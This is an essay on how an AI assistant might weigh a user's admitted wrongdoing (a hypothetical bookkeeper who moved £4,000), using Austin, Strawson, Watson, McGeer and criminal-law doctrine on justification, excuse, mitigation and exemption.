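# When an AI assistant should excuse a user's wrongdoing, mitigate it, or hold the user responsible

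## Justification, excuse, mitigation and explanation

Some people who tell an AI assistant about something they did wrong want to know why they did it, and a good answer can sound like a pardon. Criminal lawyers and moral philosophers have long sorted the things a person can say in her own defence. A justification denies that the act was wrong. An excuse accepts that it was wrong but denies blame, while mitigation only reduces the blame. An explanation can be true and still leave the blame unchanged. These distinctions are a reasonable place to begin, although lawyers developed their version for courtrooms and parts of it fit conversations with an AI assistant badly.

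In a hypothetical case, a bookkeeper admits to an assistant that she moved £4,000 of her employer's money into her own account, and asks for help understanding why she did it. What may the assistant say about what led her to do it without clearing her of blame?

Nobody can tell from those facts alone. She might have been guarding the money from someone, giving in to a threat, or hoping to pay for a holiday. Each of these would explain what she did, but she would be much more to blame in some cases than in others.

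### Austin's distinction

The classic treatment is "A Plea for Excuses", the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin's 1956 address to the Aristotelian Society, collected in *Philosophical Papers* (1961). Austin distinguishes two responses to an accusation of having done something bad, wrong or inept. Someone who offers a justification admits the act but argues that it was good, or at least permissible in the circumstances. Someone who offers an excuse concedes that the act was bad but argues that it is unfair to say baldly that they did it, and that they are only partly to blame or not to blame at all.

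Austin's example is a dropped tea-tray. "Yes, but an emotional storm was about to break out" is a justification, since breaking the china was worth it if the crash headed off a scene. "Yes, but there was a wasp" is an excuse, since dropping the tray was still a bad idea but the wasp makes it hard to hold the drop against anyone. Both replies supply true context, so an assistant that offers to "look at the context" of what a user did has not yet said whether the act was justified, excused or neither.

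Excuses come in several forms. When someone is blamed for an act, it may be unfair to say that *she* did it, because someone else influenced her, or that she did *that*, because it was partly an accident. Or the act may have been a mere by-product of something quite different she was doing. Austin noticed that a given excuse suits some verbs and not others. For example, a slip is a good excuse for stepping on someone's foot but a poor one for typing your own account number into a payment form.

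Austin also remarked that "few excuses get us out of it completely". A bookkeeper accused of theft may persuade everyone that she muddled two accounts, but she has then admitted to carelessness, which is a serious fault in a bookkeeper. An assistant that accepts an excuse and then treats the matter as closed is usually overlooking the lesser fault that the excuse admits.

Austin notes in a footnote that "blame" can mean either disapproving of an act or judging how far a person is responsible for an act that everyone agrees was bad. A user can therefore hear "I don't blame you" as "what you did was fine" when the assistant meant "I can see how it happened".

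The word "responsible" is also ambiguous. For Austin, a person who offers an excuse denies at least some responsibility. For the legal philosopher R. A. Duff, in *Excuses, Moral and Legal* (2007), she admits responsibility but denies liability. By responsibility Duff means that she must answer for what she did, and by liability that she is open to blame for it. An excuse is an answer good enough to keep her responsibility from making her liable. The disagreement is largely verbal, but Duff's usage seems to fit the bookkeeper better, because she has come to explain what she did.

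People ordinarily use "excuse" more loosely than either philosopher does. Duff points out that a student's "excuse" for missing a class is often that she was ill, which is really a justification, because ill students may miss classes. Even the "lawful excuse" in England's Criminal Damage Act 1971 covers justifications. So a user who writes "my excuse is that..." may be claiming that she did nothing wrong. Marcia Baron's *Excuses, Excuses* (2006), to which Duff was replying, also distinguishes excusing from forgiving and pardoning. Forgiving and pardoning presuppose that the person is to blame for a wrong, so an assistant that says "you can forgive yourself" has not said that she has an excuse.

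### How criminal law builds on the distinction

The American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code* (1985) is the fullest single statement of the legal scheme. It is a template for American state legislatures, and the Institute adopted its text in 1962. The code has no legal force of its own, but the Institute's director counted thirty-four state codes enacted between 1962 and 1983 that drew on it in some part.

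The Code gathers justifications in one article. Its choice-of-evils rule, which other jurisdictions call necessity, lets a person do what she believes necessary to avoid a harm, if that harm is greater than the one the offence exists to prevent and the legislature has not already settled the conflict. Its self-defence rule lets a person use force that she believes is immediately necessary to protect herself against unlawful force on that occasion. A justification under the Code is a defence only to the criminal charge and does not affect any civil claim over the same conduct.

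Duress is not in that article. The American Law Institute's version gives a defence to someone coerced by unlawful force, or the threat of it, against her or anyone else, if a person of reasonable firmness in her situation would have been unable to resist. She loses the defence if she recklessly put herself in a situation where coercion was probable. According to the commentary that the Hawaii State Legislature publishes with its own duress section, a coerced act is still voluntary because the person consciously decides to do it, but the defence exists because the penal law ought not to condemn what most people would do in the same position.

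Insanity again has a separate article, headed "Responsibility". A person is not responsible under the Code if, because of mental disease or defect, she lacked substantial capacity either to appreciate that her conduct was criminal or wrongful, or to conform it to the law. The incapacity need not be total. An abnormality that shows itself only in repeated criminal or antisocial conduct does not count as a mental disease or defect, so a defendant cannot use a string of thefts as the only proof of an illness that excuses them. Duff and other theorists call insanity an exemption instead of an excuse, a distinction P. F. Strawson also drew. An exemption is a ground for not treating someone as a responsible agent, for a time or in general. Early childhood is the other standard example.

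English law has a middle category for killings, between acquittal and a murder conviction. Under the *Coroners and Justice Act 2009*, a killer in England, Wales or Northern Ireland who lost self-control is guilty of manslaughter, not murder, if two further conditions hold. First, the loss of control must have had a "qualifying trigger": fear of serious violence from the victim, extremely grave words or deeds that gave the killer a justifiable sense of being seriously wronged, or both. Second, a person of the killer's age and sex, with normal tolerance and self-restraint, might have reacted in a similar way. A considered desire for revenge rules the defence out. In England and Wales, diminished responsibility can also reduce murder to manslaughter. The Act's official notes describe an abnormality of mental functioning, arising from a recognised medical condition, that substantially impaired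 the killer's abilities and contributed significantly to the killing.

Parliament replaced the defence of provocation with one of loss of control. Austin had used provocation as an example of an ambiguous plea. The provoked person might mean that the other man roused a passion in him, so that he was not acting wholly of his own accord, or that the injury entitled him to hit back. The new defence is ambiguous in the same way, because losing control sounds like an excuse, while a "justifiable sense of being seriously wronged" sounds like a justification.

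These partial defences apply only to murder. Someone who has taken money must make the same sort of plea to the judge at sentencing, as mitigation, which lessens blame or punishment but leaves the person responsible. Much of the American Law Institute's list of mitigating circumstances, written for states that keep the death penalty, consists of weaker versions of the full defences. It includes duress or domination by another person, a capacity impaired by mental disease or drink, the offender's youth, and circumstances that the defendant believed morally justified the act. It also includes the lack of a significant criminal record, which concerns the offender's past and not the act.

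Credit for a guilty plea has even less to do with blame. In England and Wales, as Wolcke, Gormley and Roberts explain in *Sentence Reductions for Guilty Pleas* (2025), a defendant who indicates a guilty plea at the first stage of proceedings normally gets a third off the sentence. The maximum reduction falls to a quarter after that and to a tenth on the first day of trial. Most convictions come from guilty pleas, which settled 70.3% of Crown Court cases and 78.9% of magistrates' court cases in 2024/25. The discount rewards the defendant for reducing the crime's impact on victims, sparing witnesses from having to testify, and saving public time and money. Someone who pleads guilty because the evidence is overwhelming gets the discount even if she isn't sorry.

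The Sentencing Council's *Reduction in Sentence for Guilty Plea* tells judges to consider remorse, admissions at interview and co-operation with investigators before they apply any reduction for a guilty plea. English guidance, which the legal publisher LEAP reproduces in *Factors reducing seriousness or reflecting personal mitigation*, requires the court to be satisfied that the remorse is genuine and warns that simply asserting it may not be enough. Lack of remorse should never count against the offender.

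### Six versions of the bookkeeper case

Suppose that the bookkeeper adds one sentence to her admission, and that the sentence is true.

| What she adds | Class | What follows if it is true |
| --- | --- | --- |
| She moved the money to keep it from a fraudster | Justification | The transfer was not wrong in the circumstances |
| Her manager said it was her bonus | Excuse (mistake) | The money was not hers, but she is not to blame for thinking so |
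| Someone threatened her child | Excuse (duress) | She did wrong under pressure that few could have resisted |
| She was sleepless and behind on the rent | Mitigation | She is responsible, and somewhat less to blame |
| She was psychotic | Exemption | She was not a responsible agent at the time |
| She resented her boss as she had resented her father | Bare explanation | Her blame stays as it was |

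In the fraudster version, she was justified in transferring the money if her own account was the only safe place she could reach in time, but she was not justified in keeping it. The American Law Institute's rule on confining an attacker has a similar limit. The confinement is justified only if the defender takes reasonable steps to end it as soon as she knows she safely can. If the danger passed three weeks ago and she has told nobody, her justification ended some time in those three weeks. An assistant could fairly tell her that she was right to move the money but should have moved it back by now.

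Her mistake about the bonus excuses her only if she could not reasonably have been expected to know better. Her job weakens this excuse, because a bookkeeper knows how the firm pays bonuses and that staff do not usually pay their own. A warehouse worker, by contrast, might well believe a manager who says that an odd payment is a bonus. A mistake about the law would help her even less. If she knew that the money was the firm's but thought that "borrowing" it was legal, the Code would give her a defence only in narrow circumstances, such as reasonable reliance on an official statement of the law that later proved wrong.

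The encyclopedia entry *Excuse* describes a similar court case, in which a chiropractor claimed to have filed false medical claims for a gangster under threat of death. The bookkeeper's chances with a duress defence would depend on where she lives. The Code accepts threats against another person, and so does New York's statute, published by the State Senate as *Duress*, though in New York the threatened force must be imminent. The Massachusetts jury instruction, *Duress* (2017), is stricter. The prosecution defeats the defence if it proves that there was no present and immediate threat of death or serious injury, or that the defendant had a reasonable opportunity to escape. If a man tells the bookkeeper he will hurt her child on Friday unless she pays, she might have a defence under the Code but probably not in Massachusetts.

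Sleeplessness and rent arrears fall far short of these thresholds, because a landlord's letter is not unlawful force and tiredness alone is not a mental disease. She knew whose money it was and could have left it alone, though that was harder for her than for someone rested and solvent. An assistant would be right to tell her that the arrears made the choice harder, but telling her that she had no choice would treat a mitigating factor as an excuse.

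A diagnosis of psychosis does not by itself exempt her. The legal test is whether she lacked capacity at the time and whether the illness was the cause. If she has a psychotic disorder but was well that week and wanted the money, she is not exempt. If she was ill, how hard she found it to resist is irrelevant, because she was not weighing the matter in a way that anyone could hold her responsible for. The exemption covers only the period of illness, so she still has £4,000 to return when she recovers.

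The last version may be the most interesting to her. Perhaps she took the money because her boss belittled her the way her father used to, and she had never noticed the likeness until the assistant asked. That would be a discovery, but it gives no reason in favour of taking the money, and it does not suggest that she misunderstood what she was doing or could not have stopped. It is a bare explanation, meaning a true account of why someone acted that does not justify, excuse or mitigate the act. Ward Jones's *Explanation and Condemnation* discusses the French proverb that to understand all is to forgive all, and the editor's introduction to the essay quotes Jones as calling it a truism that the kind of explanation we offer affects the judgement we make. It is harder to say which kinds have which effects, and why.

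The story about her father could become mitigating if the boss's behaviour set off a panic in which she barely knew what she was doing. But the panic would then be what reduces her blame, and the assistant would need some reason to believe it happened.

### Where the classes blur

Mistake is harder to place than the table suggests. In everyday morality, Duff argues, mistake and accident are excuses. If I break your vase because I could not have known it was there, I must still answer for the breakage, and I can offer my ignorance as an excuse. In criminal law, the same ignorance usually means that there was no offence to excuse. The prosecution has to prove a mental element, such as intention or recklessness, and an honest mistake can show that it was missing. A bookkeeper who sincerely took money for a bonus did not commit an offence that requires her to know the money was not hers, so a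 lawyer would say that she needs no excuse. She might conclude that she did nothing wrong in the everyday sense either, but she still holds £4,000 of someone else's money, though through no fault of her own.

A reasonable mistake can also come close to a justification. Suppose there was never any fraudster, only an alarming and convincing email. Baron's *Justifications and Excuses* (2005) finds theorists divided over whether a person who acts on a reasonable but mistaken belief has a justification or only an excuse. The Code takes the more generous view that the person is justified, since its choice-of-evils rule depends on what the person believed to be necessary, with exceptions for beliefs formed recklessly or negligently.

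Lawyers also dispute whether duress is an excuse or a justification. *Excuse, justification and collapse* (*Jurisprudence*, 2024) opens with a mobster who threatens to slash your face unless you commit perjury. You could have hidden or gone to the police, but you lied in court, and the jury acquits you. The usual reading is that you have an excuse. A legislature can reasonably think the perjury was wrong, because certain damage to a trial outweighs the risk of a non-deadly injury, and still sympathise with you, because many people would have done no better. But if it sympathises that much, it is unclear why it should not declare lying under a credible threat of this kind permissible. Any excuse seems to turn into a small justification in this way if the act is described narrowly enough.

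The article argues that criminal law can resist this. A legislature may count institutional considerations when it decides what is wrong, while fairness limits how much weight anyone can expect a frightened person to give them. Because morality has no legislature, the article questions whether one can keep the moral categories apart without first adopting a contested theory of what makes acts wrong. The answer may matter in practice. On a common view, third parties may lawfully help with a justified act but not with one that is merely excused, so the label could determine whether a colleague who approved the bookkeeper's transfer acted lawfully.

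Her own duress case is easier to justify than the perjury. A child's safety plainly outweighs £4,000, and the American Law Institute's text lets a defendant plead choice of evils and duress independently. But it is unclear whether the transfer was necessary. If she believed the police could have protected the child, she can hardly say that she had to pay, though a parent of reasonable firmness might still have given in. This uncertainty gives an assistant reason to word its reply modestly. "Most people would have done the same" is true even if the transfer was only excused, while "you did the right thing" is true only if it was justified.

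### Where the law is a poor guide for an assistant

All these rules depend on someone testing the plea. A defendant who relies on insanity under the Code must normally give written notice within ten days of pleading not guilty. The court then appoints at least one psychiatrist and can send the defendant to hospital for up to sixty days of examination. In England, the judge first decides whether there is enough evidence to raise the defence of loss of control, and if there is, the prosecution must disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. An assistant has only a few paragraphs typed by the person whose conduct is in question. It can work out what would follow if they were true, as in the table, but it has little means of finding out whether they are.

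The presumption of innocence does not apply here either. Duff stresses that a defendant in court has nothing to answer for until the prosecution has proved the offence. The bookkeeper has already admitted the transfer, and outside the courts people ordinarily have to answer for harm they cause even when they were not at fault. An assistant that treats her as if the offence still had to be proved misapplies a protection against state punishment to a conversation in which nobody can punish her.

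The assistant also hears only the user's side. The manager who supposedly mentioned a bonus would be an obvious witness, and the employer would have a view on whether anyone was trying to steal the money, but neither is in the chat. People normally offer an excuse to the person with the complaint, who can challenge the story, whereas here the user is offering it to a bystander.

The law also draws its lines in the wrong places for this purpose. Duress under the Code requires unlawful force, so a bookkeeper who stole to pay a blackmailer to keep an affair secret has no defence under that section, though a friend might think her considerably less to blame than an ordinary thief. The common law refuses the defence for murder, as Australia's Attorney-General's Department notes in its commentary on the country's federal code. Much of what people might confess to an assistant, such as a broken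 promise or a cruel remark to a sister, is not a crime anywhere, so the criminal law has no rule for it.

Finally, an assistant does not sentence anyone. A clean record and an early guilty plea can shorten a prison term, but it is unclear how they should change an assistant's answer. The plea discount is the hardest to apply, because telling a chatbot about the £4,000 spares no witness from testifying and saves no court time, and her employer may still not know that the money is gone. Remorse is a better reason to change the answer, since it can affect what she does next. Wolcke and colleagues observe that it may bode well for an offender's rehabilitation. An assistant that wants evidence of remorse beyond her word could ask whether she has told her employer or started to repay the money.

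## Holding someone responsible, and viewing them with detachment

In *Freedom and Resentment* (1963), the philosopher P. F. Strawson classified pleas by how they affect the feelings of the people involved, whereas criminal law classifies them by how they affect the verdict. An assistant that replies kindly risks no longer treating the user as an adult who is responsible for what she does, and this risk is easier to see in Strawson's classification than in the legal one.

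Strawson's subject was determinism, roughly the thesis that earlier causes fix everything that happens. Some philosophers, whom he called optimists, thought that blame and punishment would still be justified if determinism were true, because they usefully regulate behaviour. Pessimists replied that people must deserve blame, and that deserving it requires a kind of freedom that determinism rules out. Strawson began with how people actually react when others treat them well or badly. He thought that the optimists had lost sight of these reactions, and that the pessimists could not accept that blame needed no other basis.

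### The demand for goodwill

If someone steps on my hand by accident while trying to help me, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt. But I will resent the contempt in a way I won't resent the accident. Strawson calls resentment a reactive attitude, meaning a response to the good will, ill will or indifference that people show. Gratitude, forgiveness and hurt feelings are others. They all rest on a demand that people show each other some goodwill, though how much and in what form depends on the relationship. An employer can demand that his bookkeeper not steal from him, but not that she like him.

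People also feel indignation, which Strawson describes as resentment on someone else's behalf. He thinks that a person who resented injuries to himself but was never indignant about injuries to others would be a kind of moral solipsist. Finally, people make the same demand of themselves, and feel guilt or remorse when they fail to meet it. If the bookkeeper's transfer is discovered, her employer may resent it, a colleague may be indignant on his behalf, and she may feel guilty, all because of the same failure of regard.

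In feeling guilty, she therefore accepts a demand that her employer is entitled to make. An assistant that tries only to relieve the guilt assumes, perhaps unintentionally, that the demand was unfair or no longer matters.

Strawson holds that making the demand is the same thing as being prone to these attitudes. Someone who is indignant withdraws some goodwill from the wrongdoer, but still treats him as a member of the moral community who has violated its demands.

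### Two groups of pleas

Strawson then asks what makes resentment fade. His first group of pleas includes "He didn't mean to", "He hadn't realized" and "They left him no alternative". The group mixes excuses with justifications, but the difference did not matter for his purpose. These pleas show that the injury was compatible with the goodwill we demand. They remove resentment of that injury but leave the agent fully responsible in general. If the bookkeeper honestly believed the money was a bonus, her employer can stop resenting the transfer and still expect her to be careful, return the money and apologise for the muddle.

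The second group of pleas changes how we see the agent. Strawson's examples include "He's only a child" and "That's purely compulsive behaviour on his part". The child may well have meant to hurt someone, but a person who makes this plea is questioning whether it makes sense to address the ordinary demand to him at all. If we accept the plea, we suspend the whole range of reactive attitudes towards him, for a time or permanently. These pleas are roughly what lawyers and later philosophers call exemptions.

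Strawson also puts "He wasn't himself" and "He has been under very great strain recently" in the second group. This is awkward, because ordinary strain, such as the bookkeeper's sleeplessness and rent arrears, seems only to mitigate. Strawson discusses these cases briefly, saying that we will not resent the man for what he did when he wasn't himself, or at least will resent him less. That qualification leaves room for mitigation, but he does not say when strain suspends the demand and when it only softens the response.

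Gary Watson tried to fill this gap in *Responsibility and the Limits of Evil* (1988). Suppose you learn that a man who was extremely rude to you has just lost his job. The news explains his rudeness but doesn't show that he was polite after all. Watson suggests that your resentment loses some of its point because the man's real moral self would reject the rudeness just as you do. But Watson is unsure about this, since how someone responds under stress might equally reveal what their moral self is like under stress.

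That doubt seems stronger in the bookkeeper's case. A rude remark may be out before the speaker has thought about it. Moving £4,000 takes a login, a choice of amount and probably a false entry in the books. If she has then kept quiet for three weeks, she has had many calm moments in which to disown what she did, so "I wasn't myself" explains her silence much less well than it explains a rude remark.

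### The objective attitude

When we suspend the reactive attitudes towards someone, we tend to take up what Strawson calls the objective attitude. We see the person as someone to manage, treat, cure or train, which is different from being impartial or accurate about them. This attitude can include pity and even some kinds of love, but not resentment, gratitude, forgiveness or the love that two adults feel for each other.

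Strawson adds that if your attitude to someone is wholly objective, you can talk and even negotiate with him, but you can at most pretend to reason with him. He does not explain why, but a plausible explanation is that when I reason with you, I treat your answer as something that could show me to be wrong. If I see you only as a case to manage, I treat your answer as information about your condition and use it to decide what to say next.

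It is debatable how sharply the two attitudes conflict. Strawson says they are "profoundly" opposed but do not altogether exclude each other. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett tried to give the theory a tighter structure, hoping his failures would provoke Strawson into doing better. Bennett reports that Strawson's reply gave no reasons why the attitudes conflict.

Strawson points out that we can take the objective attitude towards normal adults, as well as towards children and people with serious mental illness. We may do so as an aid to policy, out of intellectual curiosity, or as a refuge from "the strains of involvement". Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe someone in a relationship that has become unbearable, who thinks about the other person's terrible childhood and explains their latest behaviour by the insecurities it left. The explanation may be true, but the person adopts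 it for relief, not because the other has turned out to be incapable of behaving better.

This is also how Strawson answers the pessimists. Determinism could not show that the first group of pleas always applies, because that would mean nobody ever acts with ill will. Nor could it show that everyone is abnormal. And we take the objective attitude to someone because he seems incapable of ordinary relationships or because detachment suits us, never because we have concluded that his behaviour had causes. If Strawson is right, an assistant that traces a theft to its causes gives nobody a reason to stop holding the thief responsible, unless one of those causes took away her ability to understand the demand or to meet it.

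### Robert Harris and the weight of a life history

Strawson's second group also covers people who were "peculiarly unfortunate" in their formative circumstances. Watson tests this plea on a real murderer, Robert Harris. In July 1978 Harris, who was 25, and his younger brother wanted a car for a bank robbery in California. They took one from two sixteen-year-olds, John Mayeski and Michael Baker, who were eating lunch in it. Harris promised the boys they would not get hurt. As they walked away, he shot Mayeski in the back, then chased Baker down a hill and shot him too. Both boys died. About fifteen minutes later, Harris was eating their leftover hamburgers and laughing at his brother for feeling sick. Other prisoners on death row planned a party for the day of his execution.

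Watson then turns to Harris's childhood. Harris's mother gave birth to him months early after his father beat her. His father was an alcoholic who was twice convicted of sexually assaulting his daughters. His mother came to blame Robert for her misery, and once bloodied his nose when he tried to get close to her. According to his sister, he was the most sensitive of the nine children and cried when Bambi's mother died. At 14 he was sent to federal youth detention, where he was raped several times and twice tried to kill himself.

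Most people feel differently about Harris after reading the second half of the story, and Watson asks why. Nothing in it suggests that Harris was less cruel than he seemed. The explanation also can't simply be that his history shows he was incapable of moral feeling, because the murders had already given plenty of evidence of that, and it made people angrier. If heartlessness alone exempted people from blame, being extremely evil would exempt them too.

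Incompatibilists, who think that determinism and responsibility cannot both be true, would say we soften because we now see Harris as the inevitable product of his upbringing. Watson replies that if this were right, people would stop blaming Harris when they heard the story, but they become ambivalent instead. He adds that the story does not make the murders look inevitable, since most of Harris's brothers and sisters managed fairly normal lives. Richard Holton, in *Free Will XI*, a set of teaching notes on the paper, quotes Watson's remark that the thought is "No wonder!" and not "It had to be!". But Holton wonders whether incompatibilists could make the same point using causation alone, rather than inevitability.

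Watson thinks we see Harris both as a victim and as a man who makes victims of others, and that each response is fitting although we can't combine them into one coherent attitude. The story also prompts the uncomfortable thought that I might have become as bad if I'd had the bad luck to grow up like that, so I may feel less entitled to condemn him. That thought is about the person doing the blaming and doesn't make Harris any less blameworthy.

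Craig Agule, in *Being Sympathetic to Bad-History Wrongdoers*, argues that blame and sympathy can conflict even when both are fitting. He thinks many philosophers have overlooked this conflict while treating cases like this as evidence about how a person's history affects his responsibility. On his view, we can learn more from these cases about whether and how to blame someone than about whether he was responsible. He notes that California's governor, Pete Wilson, expressed great compassion for "Robert Harris the child" while refusing Harris clemency. Litton (2005), in *"Abuse Excuse" in Capital Sentencing Trials*, uses the same case to argue that childhood abuse does not reduce responsibility merely because it may have been a cause of the crime.

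A person's history can still matter as evidence. Agule reports that a psychiatrist told the sentencing court that Harris had antisocial personality disorder, probably because of how his family had treated him, and that doctors later offered evidence of post-traumatic stress disorder and organic brain damage. If any of these conditions had left Harris unable to recognise or respond to reasons against killing, he could have pleaded exemption or at least mitigation. But the plea would rest on that incapacity, which his childhood would help explain. Agule thinks Harris could plausibly respond to reasons, because he planned a complicated crime and tried to avoid capture.

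Philosophers who doubt that anyone is responsible would reject this approach. Agule cites Derk Pereboom, who argues that Harris's history was the ultimate source of his crimes, and that outside forces shape everyone's character in the same way. If Pereboom is right, the bookkeeper is not to blame for the theft, but her father is not to blame for belittling her, and her boss is not to blame either. An assistant could not consistently use the argument to clear her while condemning them.

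If Harris's childhood did not clear him, it seems to follow that the bookkeeper's can't clear her. But feelings may work differently. Harris murdered two teenagers, so anger at him persists however sad his story becomes. A missing £4,000 doesn't provoke such lasting anger, especially when the employer is a name in a chat window, so sympathy for the child she was could easily displace any sense that she did wrong.

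### What happens when an assistant explains

Suppose the bookkeeper writes that she was furious with her boss and felt that he owed her. An assistant might reply: "When he belittled you, your nervous system went back to what it learned with your father, and taking the money was its way of feeling safe." The tone is warm, and the link with her father may be real. But by attributing what happened to her nervous system, including taking the money, the reply fails to treat her as someone who makes decisions.

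She had given a bad reason, but one the two of them could have discussed. They could have considered whether her boss owed her anything and, if he did, whether it was £4,000 and whether she was entitled to collect it without asking. The reply discusses none of this because it treats her reason as a symptom. In Strawson's terms, it makes a plea from the second group on her behalf, close to "That's purely compulsive behaviour", though she never said that she could not have stopped.

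The same slide can begin with a plea in the first group. If she says that she thought the money was a bonus, the useful questions are whether she really thought so and whether a bookkeeper should have known better. An assistant that answers by describing how stress narrows attention has turned a claim about what she believed into a claim about her condition. Talk of trauma, or of attachment (the bonds people form with those who raise them), can do this too. These explanations may be true, but an exemption needs evidence of incapacity, and an assistant that uses these terms can imply an exemption without asking for that evidence.

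An assistant can notice that it is sliding into detachment by stating outright the excuse its reply implies. Many people would want to argue if an assistant told them, "You were not a responsible adult that afternoon", but a paragraph about dysregulation and survival responses can imply the same thing and feel comforting. Strawson's pessimists similarly complained that the optimists' talk of treatment and control offended the wrongdoer's humanity.

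The comfort also has practical drawbacks. If she truly could not help taking the money, her employer has a good reason never to let her near the accounts again, and her promise not to repeat it is less reliable. Forgiveness also becomes harder to make sense of. For Strawson, asking for forgiveness means acknowledging that your action showed an attitude others could properly resent, and repudiating that attitude. A person can't do this if she believes the attitude was never hers.

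Sometimes she belongs in the second group. If she was psychotic when she moved the money, reproaching her would be cruel and pointless, and an assistant should think about getting her care. A user in acute distress may also need calming for an hour before anyone discusses what she owes. But Strawson thought that people cannot normally view an ordinary adult with this detachment for long, or completely. An assistant doesn't have this human limit, so it could speak to every user this way in every conversation.

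An assistant can still talk about causes. It could say, "It sounds as if he got to you the way your father used to, and you decided to take it out on the firm. Is that right?" Here the assistant includes the same discovery about her father, but it also describes what she did as her decision and gives her a chance to disagree.

### Whether detachment can be respectful

The charge that therapeutic explanation demeans people may seem hasty. A good doctor is detached, and patients do not usually find that insulting. Strawson's own example of a psychoanalyst also suggests that detachment need not be demeaning. The analyst suspends ordinary moral reactions, but aims to make this less necessary by helping the patient act on purposes he is conscious of. Some clinicians go further and hold patients responsible while deliberately withholding blame.

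Watson is troubled that Strawson ties holding people responsible to a readiness to see them suffer, because some people have tried to rid themselves of that readiness out of an ideal of human fellowship. His examples, which Michael Smith quotes in *Gary Watson*, are Gandhi and Martin Luther King, who confronted their oppressors with what they had done and demanded better, with little or no malice. Watson concludes that people can give up retributive feelings and still demand better of those who wrong them.

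Smith thinks we can hold someone responsible without even making a demand of him. We need only think that he had decisive reason not to cause a harm and no excuse for causing it, and be ready to trust him less if a pattern emerges. Smith imagines a café owner whose rival next door fails through rudeness and bad planning. She holds the rival responsible for the failure, though she never wished or urged him to do better, and she might hesitate if he later proposed a joint business. Her attitude is cool, but she isn't treating him as a faulty machine, because she assumes that he could have controlled himself and didn't.

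These examples show that an assistant need not sound angry, or even disappointed, to treat the bookkeeper as responsible, but they don't justify the reply about her nervous system. Gandhi and King gave up malice but still addressed their opponents as people who could answer, and Smith's café owner still assumes that her rival had a choice. The analyst is the best case for the objection, but his patient came for treatment, and he has a long time to return responsibility to the patient. The bookkeeper asked one question and may leave after one answer. So the charge holds in a narrower form: detachment demeans her when it replaces the assumption that she could have done otherwise without anyone having checked whether that assumption was false.

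A consequentialist might still ask why this matters if the therapeutic reply works, for example if users who read about their nervous systems steal less afterwards. Victoria McGeer, in *P. F. Strawson's Consequentialism*, reads Strawson as a sophisticated consequentialist, and her reading is a useful test because it gives weight to results. She calls it a minority view, but it has some support in the lecture, which Strawson ends by saying that the optimist's view is right once we radically modify it.

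McGeer argues that reactive attitudes look forward as well as back. When we resent a wrongdoer, we show her that we haven't given up on her and think she can do better. We also invite her to reply, perhaps with an apology or an indignant defence, and the exchange can end in forgiveness. People develop as moral agents through such exchanges. McGeer therefore says we should hold Harris responsible in order to develop whatever moral capacity he had, perhaps with a partial retreat to the objective attitude. This is a hopeful view, given that the state was preparing to execute him, and it doesn't explain the horror, which seems to be about the two boys and not his improvement.

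McGeer agrees with the more usual readings of Strawson about the therapeutic reply, though. She accepts that we can take a therapeutic or engineering approach to other people's behaviour, but says that to the extent we do, we lose the respect that responsible people demand from and show one another. Her account also gives consequentialists a reason to object to the reply, because if people become better moral agents by answering for what they did, an explanation that leaves the bookkeeper nothing to answer for deprives her of the practice.

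McGeer's reading does leave more to evidence. Strawson allows that we may have good reason to drop or modify a practice of blame if it lacks the effects we believed it had. If plain talk about wrongdoing made users defensive and secretive, while a gentler explanation led more of them to admit what they did and repay the money, McGeer's view would give an assistant a reason to prefer the gentler wording, but not to tell the bookkeeper that she had no choice. The bookkeeper's most important conversation is also with her employer, who cannot resent the theft, hear her out or forgive her until she tells him.

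## The view that an assistant should weigh the plea and say what was wrong

The bookkeeper has to work out what she is admitting to before she tells her employer about the £4,000. On the assessment view, an assistant should help her by weighing her defence and telling her truthfully how much of the wrong her circumstances excuse and how much she is still responsible for.

The best argument for this view is that she will act on the answer. If the assistant lets her believe that the rent arrears gave her no choice, she may repeat this to a man who can see the false entry in his books. The opposite error could hurt her just as much. Suppose her manager did call the money a bonus, and she has spent three weeks calling herself a thief because she feels sick about it. She may then confess to a crime she didn't commit. An assistant that won't discuss fault can't correct her. Neither can one that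 reassures everybody, because reassurance that a thief would also get doesn't show her that she is innocent.

Supporters can add Strawson's point that we respect people partly by expecting them to answer for themselves. The user also asked why she did it. An honest reply has to cover whether she could have acted differently, so it will bear on whether she is to blame even if the assistant never uses the word.

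To weigh a plea, though, the assistant needs some idea of which pleas are good. Austin and Duff explain what an excuse does, but not which facts can excuse someone. In *The Power of Excuses*, Paulina Sliwa (2019) lists tiredness, stress, a looming deadline, a wailing infant, poverty, duress and ignorance, and it isn't obvious what these have in common. She quotes the legal philosopher Victor Tadros, who thinks there is probably no general theory of excuses. Sliwa disagrees, and she develops her own theory by criticising two others.

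### Three accounts of what an excuse shows

The philosopher R. Jay Wallace holds that an excuse shows that the person broke no moral obligation. He can say this because he thinks obligations govern our choices first, and our bodily movements only through those choices. If I step on your foot by accident, I never chose to hurt you, so I haven't broken my obligation. Someone under duress does choose, but she chooses to do one thing to avoid suffering another, and our obligations may allow that choice. Wallace's account explains why it is irrational to accept someone's excuse and keep blaming her.

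Sliwa objects that Wallace's account turns excuses into justifications. If a villain threatens to kill my child unless I compliment his hideous sweater, my lie is permissible and I don't need an excuse for it. In her harder case, a witness gives in to police intimidation and testifies falsely, so an innocent person goes to prison. The police threats were serious, but less serious than years in prison. The witness should have held out, but the pressure may excuse her. Wallace's account doesn't allow someone to break an obligation and have an excuse. It also can't count tiredness as an excuse, because tired people have the same obligations as everyone else and can act quite intentionally. An assistant that followed Wallace would have to tell the sleepless bookkeeper either that she had done nothing wrong or that her exhaustion was irrelevant.

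The second account goes back to David Hume. In Richard Brandt's version, a person has an excuse if her wrong act does not show a defect of character. The act is still wrong, and the account fits the thought that someone under severe stress is not herself. But a friend who has betrayed my secret can't excuse himself by pointing out that he is generally discreet. Holly Smith therefore replaces character with motive. In her view, an excuse blocks the natural inference from a wrongful act to a reprehensible motive.

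Sliwa gives two counterexamples to the idea that wrongdoers are excused exactly when their motives aren't reprehensible. In the first, a worker is furious at a colleague's obnoxious remarks and pours coffee into his lap. She wants to scald him, which is a reprehensible motive, but the provocation may still excuse her. In the second, a student cheats in a test to avoid disappointing her parents. Her motive is hardly reprehensible, but she has no excuse.

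Assistants will probably meet the student more often than the worker. Many people who do wrong have an ordinary or even kind motive, such as keeping a roof over their children. "You were only trying to look after your family" may describe a user's motive correctly and still leave her thinking that it clears her. An assistant may be tempted to say "This doesn't sound like who you are" for the same reason. Sliwa allows that acting out of character can be evidence of an excuse, since if we know that a person always means well, something else must have gone wrong. But that evidence depends on knowing the person, and an assistant may have only ten minutes of conversation to go on.

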